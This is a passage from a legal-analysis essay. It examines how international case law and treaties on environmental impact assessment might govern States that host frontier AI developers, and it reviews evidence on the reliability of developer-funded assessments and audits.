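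*Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari* reads the same passage the opposite way. Bhandari thought that *Pulp Mills* had made assessment compulsory but left both its content and its procedure to domestic law. With so little guidance from the Court or anyone else, he wrote, one could plausibly argue that international law sets no binding minimum. He called this "less than ideal".

Bhandari's reading fits the wording of the judgment better than Donoghue's. The Court quoted the 2010 passage unchanged and, in paragraph 157, called it a "reference to domestic law", which is what a renvoi is. But Donoghue is right that the reference is conditional. The two views lead to different results when a State follows its own law exactly and the law is bad. That State has done its duty if the renvoi is complete, but a court can still find it careless if diligence governs, which is the reading a neighbour of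 an AI-hosting State would need.

Dugard called the idea of a simple renvoi to domestic law "incorrect" and tried to separate what domestic law governs from what international law requires. Domestic law governs which authority is responsible and the assessment's format, duration and procedure. But a document does not qualify as an assessment unless it covers certain matters, which he took from the International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles on prevention. It must connect the risk to the harm that could result, evaluate the possible impact across the border, and cover effects on people, property and the environment in other States. A State that does all this without sufficient care may still be in breach.

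That is a low minimum, but a study that stopped at the border would not meet it, and Dugard believed Nicaragua's had stopped there. He was less convincing when he listed the rules that the Court itself had recognised as inherent in an assessment, because most of them concern when a State must assess and who must prove that it did, and they set few requirements for the document's contents.

Dugard and Donoghue also disagreed about where the duty comes from. Donoghue was not confident that custom contains a separate rule on EIAs, though a State that went ahead with a risky project without one "would be hard pressed to explain" its decision. Dugard insisted on a separate rule, because a general duty of diligence is vague and a State can claim afterwards to have met it in some other way. Brunnée compares the two opinions in *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* and concludes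 that the legal status of the duty may be less settled than it looks. If the duty is only one aspect of diligence, a host State might argue that some other precaution, such as a licence condition, served the same purpose as an assessment.

Donoghue expressly left aside ultrahazardous activities and the legal consequences of private activities not attributable to the State. She favoured flexibility when considering a road and a dredging programme, both run by governments, so her preference need not carry over to a private company's frontier model.

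### A proposed minimum

Bhandari proposed filling the gap with the eight items in UNEP's Principle 4, as the least that an assessment should contain. He admired the Espoo Convention, the European treaty that Argentina had cited in *Pulp Mills*, but thought some of its obligations too onerous for every country. Critics had already complained that Espoo drew on the domestic laws of rich nations. He therefore treated Espoo as a standard to strive for and a starting point for a future world treaty.

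Bhandari borrowed more from Espoo on when to assess. A State can avoid every requirement on content by declaring its project harmless, and he feared that governments would abuse this freedom. Espoo's first appendix lists 22 kinds of activity, including oil refineries, large dams and pulp mills that produce at least 200 tonnes a day. He suggested that any listed activity planned near an international border should automatically need an EIA, and that other polluting activities could need one too. A government that pleaded an emergency would carry a heavy burden of proof. If a private company proposed the project, the host State would have to make sure that someone completed the assessment and sent it to the neighbour.

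Bhandari is not quite clear about which States the minimum would apply to. In one place he offers it for any State conducting an assessment, and in another for cases where no domestic legislation guides the assessment. Under the narrower version, a State without rules would have to meet the minimum but a State with poor rules would not, which he can hardly have intended. A State that hosts AI developers and has no law on assessing their models would fall under both versions. His list of activities would be less useful for AI, because it includes neither AI models nor data centres, and distance from a border has little to do with the harm a model can do.

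### Flexibility and the risk of abuse

Donoghue's case for flexibility is good, though limited. Bhandari did not really answer it, because he only suggested a minimum content for assessments and did not try to show that States already follow it as custom.

But the order of steps in the 2015 judgment makes abuse easier. The Court said that the State must notify its neighbour if the EIA confirms a risk. Brunnée finds it unclear whether the Court meant the steps to be strictly sequential, but thinks it more plausible that it did, because it drew on the International Law Commission's articles, which set out the duties in sequence. On that reading, the neighbour never receives a thin study that finds no risk. The neighbour's scrutiny was the best defence of *Pulp Mills*, but it would be missing when the study is poorest.

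Donoghue recognised this difficulty and read the judgment less strictly. In her view, diligence may require a State to notify its neighbour before finishing the assessment, since it may need the neighbour's help to make the assessment reliable. Only Nicaragua could take samples from the San Juan or allow Costa Rica to take them, so it is hard to see how Costa Rica alone could have studied the road's effect on the river.

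A court can later correct a bad screening decision, as the judges did with the road. But the road was easy to check, because anyone could measure its distance from the river. The dredging was harder to check because Nicaragua refused Costa Rica's main expert access to the San Juan. Dugard complained that Nicaragua had either not measured the river's flow or not disclosed the results. He thought that such conduct should affect the burden of proof, and cited *Corfu Channel*, where the Court had recognised that a State's exclusive control of its territory limits the evidence available to others. Discretion over the content of an assessment is tolerable when outsiders can see enough to object. With a frontier model they mostly could not, because much of the evidence is in the developer's own test results, and an affected State would be at least as badly placed as Costa Rica was.

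### The climate opinions of 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of a commission of small island States. Article 206 of the Law of the Sea Convention requires States to assess planned activities that may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the sea. ITLOS (2024) held that each State determines the content and procedure of such an assessment in its own legislation, and quoted the *Pulp Mills* passage in support. That passage covers only content, so the Tribunal's holding is slightly wider. On this point the Tribunal did not cite the Court's 2015 sentence about the circumstances of each case.

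The Tribunal was stricter about when a State must assess. The duty arises when the State has "reasonable grounds for believing" that an activity may do harm, a phrase that leaves it some discretion, as the arbitrators in the *South China Sea* case noted in 2016. But the Tribunal held that the potential for harm must be determined objectively, from facts and scientific knowledge, and that precaution may narrow the State's discretion further. The duty covers private projects as well as public ones. As in the San Juan judgment, review is firm on whether a State must assess and light on what the assessment must include.

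The Tribunal said that Article 206 "does not preclude" an assessment of cumulative and socio-economic effects, so a State may include them but does not have to. In its conclusion it went further on cumulative effects, holding that States must assess activities that may seriously harm the sea through greenhouse gas emissions, "including cumulative effects". The Convention also requires States to report the results, either by publishing them or by giving them to an international organisation that should pass them on to all States. *Pulp Mills* sets no general duty to publish. A party whose domestic law kept every assessment secret would therefore breach the Convention, even if it were free to choose their contents.

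The International Court of Justice gave its own climate opinion in July 2025, published by the United Nations as *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). In paragraph 297 the Court described the duty to assess industrial projects as one expression of "a more general rule requiring the assessment of risks to the environment". It repeated that custom does not specify the scope or content of an assessment. From this, and because diligence varies with context, it concluded that an assessment of climate harm must take account of the specific character of the risk. The Court thus looked first to the nature of the risk, whereas in 2010 it had turned to domestic legislation to fill the same gap in customary law. It quoted the passage on domestic legislation again in the next paragraph.

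In paragraph 298, the Court thought it might be reasonable for a State to assess the risk from emissions through general procedures covering different kinds of activity, because emissions from many sources add up. That would not rule out examining particular projects for their own effects, including downstream effects, which arise when others use what the project produces. The Court considered it important that all States provide for and conduct EIAs of particularly significant projects, "on the basis of the best available science". Elsewhere in the opinion, it explained that diligence requires more as harm becomes more probable and serious, and that current standards, even non-binding ones, help to show what diligence means.

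These are the Court's most helpful sentences on content so far, but "It considers it important" is weaker than "States must", and the opinion is only advisory. The approach would suit AI fairly well. Much of the harm that a frontier model could do would come from people who use it after release, so an assessment that ignored misuse would miss the specific character of the risk. A host State could set general rules for all developers and require a separate study of the most capable models. However, the opinion concerns greenhouse gases and sets no rule about AI, and a State could reply that the Court was speaking of the environment throughout.

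The Court's 2025 wording on notification is also a little looser than its 2015 wording. In 2025 it wrote that the duty to notify exists where planned activities create a risk of significant harm and notification is necessary to determine how to prevent that harm. It did not repeat the 2015 requirement that an assessment must first have confirmed the risk. But it cited the 2015 judgment for the point, so it may not have intended any change.

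A month later, a resolution of the Institute of International Law, a private association of international lawyers, also left the content of assessments open. *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) covers only the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. Article 5 requires States to ensure that someone assesses the risk of harm, including through an EIA, when there are "plausible indications" that an activity may cause it, but it does not specify what the assessment should include.

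The Institute was more exact on other points. The assessment must come before the State undertakes *or permits* the activity, whereas the Court in *Pulp Mills* required only that it come before implementation. The definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous impacts, so a State could not leave out a catastrophe just because it was unlikely. States must also notify others when an assessment indicates a risk or when they learn of one in some other way, so a favourable study would not remove the duty to notify. The resolution does not bind States, but the Institute evidently found these points easier to agree on than a list of contents.

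### Treaties that fix the content

States have agreed on the contents of impact assessments when they have negotiated a treaty to settle them. Appendix II of the Espoo Convention sets out what an assessment must contain, and Bhandari identified four requirements in it that go beyond the 1987 guidelines. An assessment must state the project's purpose and consider the alternative of doing nothing. It must also disclose its prediction methods, assumptions and data, and outline how monitoring will continue after the project is complete.

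The requirement to disclose methods and assumptions would have been useful in the dispute over how to model the River Uruguay. It is also the requirement most likely to expose a slanted study, because readers who know the assumptions can test them. Espoo also limits the host State's control over screening, since an inquiry commission can settle a disagreement between two parties about whether a project is likely to have a significant impact across the border. The host must also let the affected State's public take part, and must send that State its final decision with reasons.

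The Espoo Convention binds only its parties, which do not include the United States or China. Donoghue observed that it remains largely a treaty among European States and Canada, although countries elsewhere may now join, and she warned against treating its text as evidence of what customary law requires of all States.

In June 2023, governments adopted a newer treaty with a wider membership, the agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (the BBNJ Agreement). ITLOS noted in its 2024 opinion that the agreement has detailed provisions on the thresholds for assessment, the process and the reports. The agreement entered into force on 17 January 2026, 120 days after Morocco became the sixtieth State to ratify it. On that date it had 83 parties and 145 signatories (International Institute for Sustainable Development, *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*, 2026). The United Nations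 has scheduled the first conference of the parties for 11 to 22 January 2027. The agreement binds the States that have ratified it (American Society of International Law, 2026), so signing alone does not bind a State to its assessment rules.

In light of the two treaties, the 2010 ruling looks more like a default than a principle that States ought to choose the contents of assessments themselves. The Court turned to domestic law because no binding text set those contents. If Argentina and Uruguay had both been parties to Espoo, Uruguay would have had to meet the terms of Appendix II, whatever its own legislation required. A State keeps the discretion where it has accepted no such text, and neither Espoo's list of activities nor the agreement on the high seas supplies one for frontier models.

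## When a thin or self-serving assessment breaches international law

No court has set out a general test of whether an EIA is good enough. But the decisions since 2010 suggest six questions that a court could put to a host State:

1. Did anyone carry out an assessment at all?
2. If the State decided that the project did not need one, was it right?
3. Did the assessment come early enough to affect the project?
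4. Did it cover harm to other States?
5. Was it thorough enough for a project of that size and danger?
6. If the developer wrote it, did anyone check it on the State's behalf?

The legal authority is weaker for items further down the list. Costa Rica lost in 2015 because it had no assessment, had not shown that its road was harmless, and offered only studies done after work began. No State has lost before the International Court of Justice because its assessment was too narrow, too thin or unchecked, so a case on those grounds has to rely on commentary, one arbitral award and the general duty of due diligence.

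### Missing, mistaken and late assessments

A State most clearly breaches international law when it lets a risky project go ahead with no assessment. The State must also be able to show that the assessment exists. The International Court of Justice gave no weight to Costa Rica's unproved claim that it had made a preliminary assessment.

The Court found that Costa Rica had not assessed the impact of its road, so it saw no need to decide whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua. This is a slightly perverse result, since a State that skips the assessment avoids a separate finding that it failed to notify its neighbour. The remedy for a purely procedural breach is also weak, usually only a declaration that the State acted wrongfully.

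When a State decides that a project needs no EIA, the Court requires "an objective evaluation of all the relevant circumstances", so a minister's sincere belief that the project is harmless is not enough. The Court assessed the risk from Costa Rica's road by the road's size and surroundings. For an AI training run, the equivalents might be how much computing power it uses, what dangerous abilities the developer's earlier models had, and how many people will be able to use the new model.

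The Court reviews a State's conclusion about risk more closely than the reasoning behind it, as it did with Nicaragua's dredging. Challenging the State's screening is therefore of little use when outsiders cannot establish the risk themselves.

The rule against assessing too late is about as firm as the rule against not assessing at all. It is less clear when a State needs a new assessment for an activity already under way, which matters for a company that trains one model after another on the same computers. In the draft commentary to its 2001 articles, the International Law Commission wrote that a State should require fresh authorisation for a major change that may increase the risk, such as extra production capacity or "large-scale employment of new technology in an existing activity". A much larger training run would fit either example reasonably well. The articles do not bind States,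 but a government would struggle to argue that an assessment of an early model covered all its successors.

### The South China Sea award

The main example of a tribunal finding a State's assessment documents inadequate is the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016). The Philippines brought the case under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, and China refused to take part. From the end of 2013, China built artificial islands on seven coral reefs in the Spratly Islands, creating about 12.8 million square metres of land from dredged coral, rock and sand.

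The arbitrators applied the duty to assess in Article 206 of the Convention, which binds a State only "as far as practicable". They held that, given the scale of the construction, China could not reasonably have doubted that it might do significant harm. Chinese officials had said repeatedly that they had carried out thorough studies, which the arbitrators compared with Costa Rica's unsupported claim about its road. But neither the arbitrators, nor their appointed experts, nor the Philippines could find any report resembling an EIA that would satisfy Article 206, or even China's own 2002 EIA law.

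They did find two documents from China's State Oceanic Administration, a statement and a report, but both fell short of the Chinese law's requirements. The law requires an assessment to be "objective, open and impartial" and to consider the effects on the environment comprehensively. For construction projects, the assessment must also predict and evaluate the likely impacts and suggest how to monitor them.

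The arbitrators also found the Chinese documents "far less comprehensive" than EIAs that other international courts had reviewed, and than EIAs for foreign building projects that the Chinese scientists had cited. Their complaint was about coverage, and they did not mention length. As examples of fuller assessments, they cited volumes that Uruguay had filed in *Pulp Mills*. Argentina had attacked those mill assessments as incomplete in that case, which was decided six years earlier.

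The arbitrators found that China had breached Article 206 because it had not communicated an assessment, so these criticisms did not decide the case. They said that they could not definitely find either that China had prepared an EIA or that it had failed to. They did not need to settle that question, because Article 206 also requires a State to communicate its assessment. They had asked China directly for a copy and received none. China had found ways to pass on other statements while staying out of the proceedings, so they had "no doubt" that it could have drawn attention to an EIA if it had wished.

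The award is therefore weaker authority on thin assessments than it first appears. In *Assessing Environmental Impact and the Duty to Cooperate*, Scanlon and Beckman (2018) raise concerns about its reasoning on assessment and argue that other approaches could have led to stronger outcomes for the marine environment. The arbitrators could, for example, have held that China had made no EIA because its documents fell too far below the standard to count as one, and they came close to saying so. As it is, a host State whose project falls outside the Convention might avoid the ground on which China lost, because customary law imposes no general duty to publish an assessment.

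The arbitrators' treatment of domestic law is more useful to an affected State. The renvoi to domestic law protected Uruguay in *Pulp Mills*, but China's own legislation counted against it in the South China Sea case. A commentary published by ASIL, the American Society of International Law, describes the International Court of Justice as the "more hesitant" body on the components of an EIA, although the arbitrators agreed with its rationale. Oddly, the arbitrators' method leaves a State that writes good rules and ignores them more exposed than a State that writes none. If a State has no rules, a tribunal could still compare its assessment with others of the same kind.

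The case also shows how testing can expose a slanted assessment. Experts appointed by the arbitrators checked the Chinese scientists' claims one by one. The scientists had said that the builders tried to avoid the spawning seasons of several fish, but satellite and aerial images showed construction during those months. They had also said that the builders controlled fine sand to protect water quality, but the images showed more sediment in the water near every site. The experts accepted the Chinese descriptions of conditions at the reefs as accurate, but found the Chinese assessment of the damage "largely in disagreement with the available information".

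Self-serving studies may often combine sound data with an unduly comfortable conclusion in this way. The arbitrators relied on the experts' work when they found that China had harmed the marine environment in breach of other articles of the Convention, but not when they found that it had breached Article 206. So the slant did not itself breach the duty to assess, but it left China's account of the damage with no credibility.

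### Narrow, thin and unchecked assessments

The best-supported complaint about an assessment's content is that it does not address harm abroad. Even Uruguay accepted in *Pulp Mills* that an assessment must cover such harm, and the International Law Commission explained in its commentary that States at risk "need to know what possible harmful effects" an activity might have on them.

Another argument comes from the San Juan judgment, where the Court rejected Costa Rica's later studies partly because they "did not evaluate the risk of future harm". The judges evidently looked at what a document evaluated before deciding whether it counted as an EIA. By the same reasoning, a study that ignores cross-border harm has not evaluated the risk that made the study necessary. Nicaragua's study is not a real precedent against this, because the Court never decided whether it was adequate. A court that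 found a real cross-border risk would probably find a breach if the study ignored it, though no court has yet done so on this ground alone.

A case based on superficiality is harder to win. Paragraph 205 of *Pulp Mills* requires a State to have regard to a project's nature and magnitude, and the South China Sea arbitrators showed how to compare one assessment with others. The Commission also cited the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, about fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the State of Washington. The tribunal called the scientific study before it "probably the most thorough" ever made of an area polluted by industrial smoke, but a court cannot infer from that praise how poor a study may be before it fails. Since the International Court of Justice was so easily satisfied about Botnia's choice of site, a State will probably lose only if its study is glaringly inadequate for the project.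 A two-page assessment of the largest model yet trained would very likely fail, but two hundred pages of mediocre testing might well pass.

A State does not breach international law merely by letting the developer write the assessment. The Commission left the choice of author to each State. But it presumed that the State would designate an authority to evaluate the assessment on the government's behalf, and that the State "will accept responsibility for the conclusions reached by that authority". The authority need not be a government body, so a State can delegate both the writing and the evaluation, but it remains responsible for the result.

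The International Court of Justice's own statements also support a duty to check assessments. In *Pulp Mills*, it treated the supervision of private operators as part of due diligence. It also refused to accept the mill companies' briefings in place of Uruguay's own information, but that ruling concerned a treaty duty to inform, so it supports a duty to check only by analogy. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court discussed EIAs under the heading of due diligence, which suggests that the duty covers how a State handles the study as well as whether it has one.

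The Commission also wrote that States need not involve themselves in the operation of a private activity, and that their obligation is limited to setting up a regulatory framework and applying it. A host State could argue that a rule requiring developers to assess their models is such a framework, but the better view seems to be that a State that files the reports unread has not applied it. That view depends on the Commission's commentary, and the Court has not yet condemned a State for failing to check a private company's assessment.

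### Who has to prove what

In *Pulp Mills* the Court applied the ordinary rule that a party asserting a fact must prove it. It refused to let precaution reverse that burden and rejected Argentina's argument that the 1975 Statute placed an equal burden on both sides. It added that the respondent State should still co-operate by providing any evidence it held that could help the judges.

The effect of this rule depends on whether the complaint is that there was no assessment or that the assessment was inadequate. An affected State can hardly prove that an assessment does not exist, so in practice the host State has to produce one, which neither Costa Rica nor China did. Once the host State has produced a document, the affected State must show what is missing or wrong and why that matters. This burden is heaviest when the assessment looks respectable, as self-serving assessments often do.

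To meet that burden, the affected State needs experts. In *Pulp Mills* both governments filed studies by their own consultants, and the Court also had studies commissioned by the International Finance Corporation. A judge asked the two sides how much weight to give such documents. Argentina said the author should have no personal interest in the outcome and should not work for the government, and that the judges should also consider how careful, complete and accurate the report was. Uruguay said the Court should treat reports written for the litigation with caution and give "special weight" to those by a competent international organisation and its consultants.

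The Court declined to rank the studies and said it would determine the facts itself. But it complained that some scientists had addressed it as members of the legal teams. If they had appeared as expert witnesses, the judges and the other side could have questioned them.

A developer's report on its own model would fare badly under Argentina's criteria, because the company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but better under Uruguay's, because the company would normally have written it before any litigation began. The Court declined to choose between the two, so future judges are free to rely on such a report if they find it persuasive.

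*Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010) argues that judges could not do this work alone. The dissenters thought a court needs help to tell whether a two-dimensional or three-dimensional model suits a river, or what chain of events leads to an algal bloom. Yet the majority required Argentina to prove claims that the Court could not fully understand without expert advice. The dissenters accused the Court of asking "a few token questions" and then withdrawing to deliberate.

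In their joint dissent in *Pulp Mills*, Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma described two better procedures. The Court could have asked the parties to bring experts for questioning, or it could have appointed its own under Article 50 of its Statute and let both sides comment on their report. It had used Article 50 in *Corfu Channel*, when three naval experts studied whether Albania could have seen mine-laying off its coast. World Trade Organization panels usually appoint three to six experts and hold a meeting where the parties can comment on their reports.

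Al-Khasawneh and Simma also objected to what they called "experts fantômes", specialists whom the Court consults privately under an oath of confidentiality. The parties never see the advice and cannot correct it.

Judge Yusuf voted with the majority on the result but shared the dissenters' concern. In *Declaration of Judge Yusuf*, he wrote that an expert report ordered by the Court would have made its technical findings more transparent and given the parties more confidence in them. Practice has since improved. In the San Juan cases, some of the specialists engaged by Costa Rica and Nicaragua testified as experts. Lima, in a thesis on the Court's use of experts, finds a more active approach after *Pulp Mills* and notes that the Court used Article 50 in a later case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. In a speech published by the ICJ (2018), the speaker called the parties' experts valuable but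 said that the Court may still need to appoint its own.

Völkerrechtsblog's *On the Science-Coloured Glasses of the ICJ* goes further, arguing that the 2025 climate opinion gave scientific knowledge a central role, whereas the *Pulp Mills* majority avoided it as much as possible. But the judges in the climate proceedings all accepted the main body of climate science. A court would find no comparable agreement about the dangers of a frontier AI model, so it would need experts more and might have more trouble choosing them.

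### When a company holds the evidence

The South China Sea arbitrators could check China's claims against satellite images even though China gave them nothing. Images cannot show what an AI model can do, so an affected State would have to test the released product, if there is one. It could not test the versions the developer uses internally or see the training records and any results the company chose not to publish.

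The host State may also have a legal ground for secrecy. Article 14 of the Commission's articles, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), allows a State to withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets. The State must still co-operate in good faith and provide as much information as it can in the circumstances.

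*Corfu Channel* supports arguments both for and against drawing inferences when a state controls the evidence. Because Albania had exclusive control of its territory, the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. But when Britain refused to hand over naval orders, citing secrecy, the Court did not hold the refusal against it. The South China Sea arbitrators were more willing to draw a conclusion from China's silence, though they concluded only that China could have pointed to an assessment if it had wanted to.

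Much would probably depend on what the host State's own officials had seen. If they had examined the developer's data, the State could produce a record of its review with the secrets removed. It could also let an expert appointed by the Court test the model on the company's premises. The Court's rules entitle both sides to comment on the expert's report, so some of the findings would reach the affected State. A government worried about secrecy might prefer the judges to consult a specialist in private, the practice Al-Khasawneh and Simma condemned.

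If the officials had never obtained the data, the State would have nothing to withhold. It could hardly rely on the company's trade secrets to explain why it had not checked the assessment, because the State had its own duty to supervise the company. The lack of any record would then be evidence that the State had not been vigilant. No judgment has gone this far, but this inference would be consistent with the duty to co-operate over evidence, and with the dissenters' view that respect for procedural obligations is "an essential indicator" of whether a State has met its substantive ones.

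### Four files for one training run

Suppose a company plans a training run several times larger than any before it. Tests showed that its previous model could help a skilled attacker shut down power stations. The host State knows this and lets the run proceed, and another State sues before any accident has happened. Suppose also that the duty to assess covers AI and that a court has jurisdiction, though neither is assured. The outcomes below are inferences from the cases, not settled law.

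If the government's file contains no assessment, the State would very probably be in breach. Its only defence would be to show that the run posed no significant cross-border risk, and the court would examine that question for itself. The test results for the previous model would help the claimant establish such a risk, since an attack on a power station does physical damage and can be launched from another country. A domestic law exempting AI from assessment would be no defence.

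A state would probably also be in breach if the file held a developer's report that covered the data centre's use of electricity and water, the privacy of domestic users and the model's reliability, but not harm abroad. Such a report does not evaluate the risk that made it necessary.

The answer is less clear if the report examines whether the model can help attack power stations but never mentions other countries. A pulp mill's effluent flows in a particular direction, but a model can assist an attacker about equally well anywhere, so the host State could reasonably say that its report covers foreign harm in substance. The claimant would answer that nobody had considered whether foreign power stations have different equipment and weaker defences. A court might accept the State's argument if the tests were good, since the Commission asked for an evaluation of the possible harm and did not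 prescribe a separate chapter on it.

The hardest case is a full developer report that no official has checked. The report covers misuse abroad, describes the tests, notes uncertainties and concludes that the company's safeguards are sufficient. Because the report is complete, the affected State would have to challenge the host State's conduct instead. It would rely on the duty of vigilance over private operators and on the Commission's presumption that some authority will evaluate the assessment. The host State would reply that domestic law determines an assessment's content, that its law required no more, and that nobody has shown the report to be wrong.

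*Pulp Mills* does not settle whether a State breaches international law by accepting a company's assessment without reviewing it, because Uruguay said its environment agency had reviewed the mill companies' studies. A court that followed the majority's approach to evidence might dismiss the claim for lack of proof. A court that took due diligence seriously would ask for the State's record of its review and find none. The second approach seems more faithful to the idea that the State owes the duty, but the government would still have an arguable defence.

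Finally, suppose a public body has reviewed the same report and has had access to the model. The text is the same, but the State now has evidence of its own care and has probably met its duty to assess, even if the model later causes harm.

Timing complicates this favourable outcome, because a public body cannot test a model before it exists but cannot wait until training is over either. It would have to examine the plan and the company's earlier models before the training run, and then test the new model as it develops. The Court's separate requirements of prior assessment and continuous monitoring fit that sequence fairly well. The officials would also need the power to delay the run or attach conditions to it. If they could only examine the model, a court might doubt that they exercised any control over the company.

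If the review confirmed a significant risk to other States, the host State would have to notify and consult them. Under the Commission's articles, it would have to wait up to six months for a reply before authorising the activity. But consultation does not give the affected States a veto. In *Pulp Mills* the Court held that once the treaty's period for negotiation had ended without agreement, Uruguay could go on building "at its own risk". A host State that had properly reviewed its developer's report and consulted the affected States could probably let the training run proceed over their objections.

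## How reliable assessments are when the developer writes or pays for them

A developer's report that no official has checked is a hard case in law partly because it may be accurate. Environmental regulators have long experience with developers' reports, since companies commonly write their own impact statements or hire the consultants who do. The best evidence on how often such reports mislead concerns a slightly different document, the pollution audit, which measures what a plant already emits.

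### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chooses and pays. The auditors visit three times a year, take samples, and report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

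Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board. They put 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, under a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- the auditor received a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a central fund;
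- staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-measurements earned more, with 52,500 rupees an audit for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent over it. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of the plants just below the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. The engineers found only 19 per cent there. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors'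 readings falsely showed compliance. Under the reform, the rate of false reports was about 80 per cent lower, at 5 or 6 per cent.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported more pollution at plants that did not choose or pay them, so a few dishonest firms probably don't explain the difference.

Plants with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the largest cuts were at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from the board, which reserved its harshest penalties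 for readings far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the trial cannot show which parts caused the results. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but it began at the same time for every plant under the reform. Roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not hold in other industries or countries. The auditors were measuring pollution, whereas an environmental impact assessment forecasts it. Forecasts are probably easier to slant because nobody can check them against samples before the mill is built, though the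 trial did not test this.

The board already believed that the audits were inaccurate, which may be the most awkward detail for a host State, and its review of them was mostly a formality. Gujarat had the regulatory framework that the International Law Commission expects of a State and received reports every year, but the government learned little from them about which plants were breaking the law.

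### Forecasts compared with outcomes

A forecast can be audited only once the project exists, by comparing the result with the prediction. The most encouraging study comes from Britain. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), Wood, Dipper and Jones used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions about 28 projects. They could test 488 predictions, of which 383 (79 per cent) were accurate or nearly so. Only six unpredicted impacts had occurred.

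Wood and colleagues could not test the other 377 predictions, mainly because the data were missing, the wording was vague or it was too early to tell. A consultant might use vague wording for an awkward impact, so the untested predictions may well be less accurate than the tested ones. The confirmed predictions make up 44 per cent of all 865.

An earlier Australian audit by R. C. Buckley, published in 1991, was less favourable. Buckley reviewed 181 impact statements and found the predictions less than 50 per cent accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*, which relies on Joanne Treweek's account. That figure may not be comparable with the British one, because calling a prediction "50 per cent accurate" can mean that it missed by a factor of two, whereas the British study sorted predictions into accurate and inaccurate.

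Mines have a poor record in the American studies. Maest, Kuipers and colleagues reviewed the impact statements for 70 large mines in *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*, and compared predicted with actual water quality at 24 of them. Water-quality problems appeared at nearly all the mines that were close to water and had a moderate to high potential for acid drainage or leaching. Twenty-four mines are too few to estimate a rate for the industry. Earthworks, which campaigns against mining pollution, helped to fund the project, as Kuipers, Maest and colleagues disclose in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (2008). That funding could have influenced the researchers, just as a mining company's money could influence its consultants, although measured water quality leaves less room for influence.

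More recent audits in British Columbia have looked at promised benefits. Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Years late and millions short*, compared the economic forecasts for coal mines with what the mines delivered. CTV News reports in *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis* that the three mines reached only 59 per cent of the original projection on at least one measure between 1999 and 2019. The province's mining association called the information outdated and the picture inaccurate. Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey (2025), in *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector*, add that no government agency systematically checks whether mines deliver what they promised. Because officials weigh a project's benefits against its harms, a company gains from overstating the benefits as well as from understating the harms.

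*Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, states that studies rarely miss an impact but often over- or under-predict its size. *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance*, a review of Indian assessments of very large projects, found that identifying impacts was the least troublesome stage. A developer's report will therefore usually mention a danger but may misstate its size.

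None of these audits compares developer-funded studies with others. They show how wrong such forecasts can be, but not how much of the error comes from the funding and how much from the difficulty of forecasting.

### How bias enters

Consultants can reach a conclusion that suits the developer without giving any false figures. Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, read 68 recent statements to see how the writers had reached their conclusions. They took about ten from each of seven jurisdictions, including California, Brazil, Queensland, and England and Wales, and did not visit the projects.

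A developer's influence can enter an assessment through the choice of scope. Nine of the statements concerned mines at risk of acid drainage, which can last for decades or centuries after a mine closes. Most of the nine assessed effects for no more than four years after closure, and only one covered as long a period as the scientific literature would suggest. An assessment that ends within four years would omit the main danger even if all its figures were correct.

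The writers have even more freedom in deciding which impacts count as "significant". Singh and colleagues found that 69 per cent of the statements did not clearly describe their criteria, and that every statement relied on professional judgement for most or all of its findings. The typical statement found two significant impacts. About a fifth of the statements rated impacts both before and after the developer's planned countermeasures. In these, the writers first rated 447 impacts with a proposed countermeasure as significant, then downgraded 425 of them to "not significant". No statement in the full sample assessed both how well the countermeasures would work and how uncertain that was. Some countermeasures committed the developer to very little, with wording such as "where feasible" or "will attempt".

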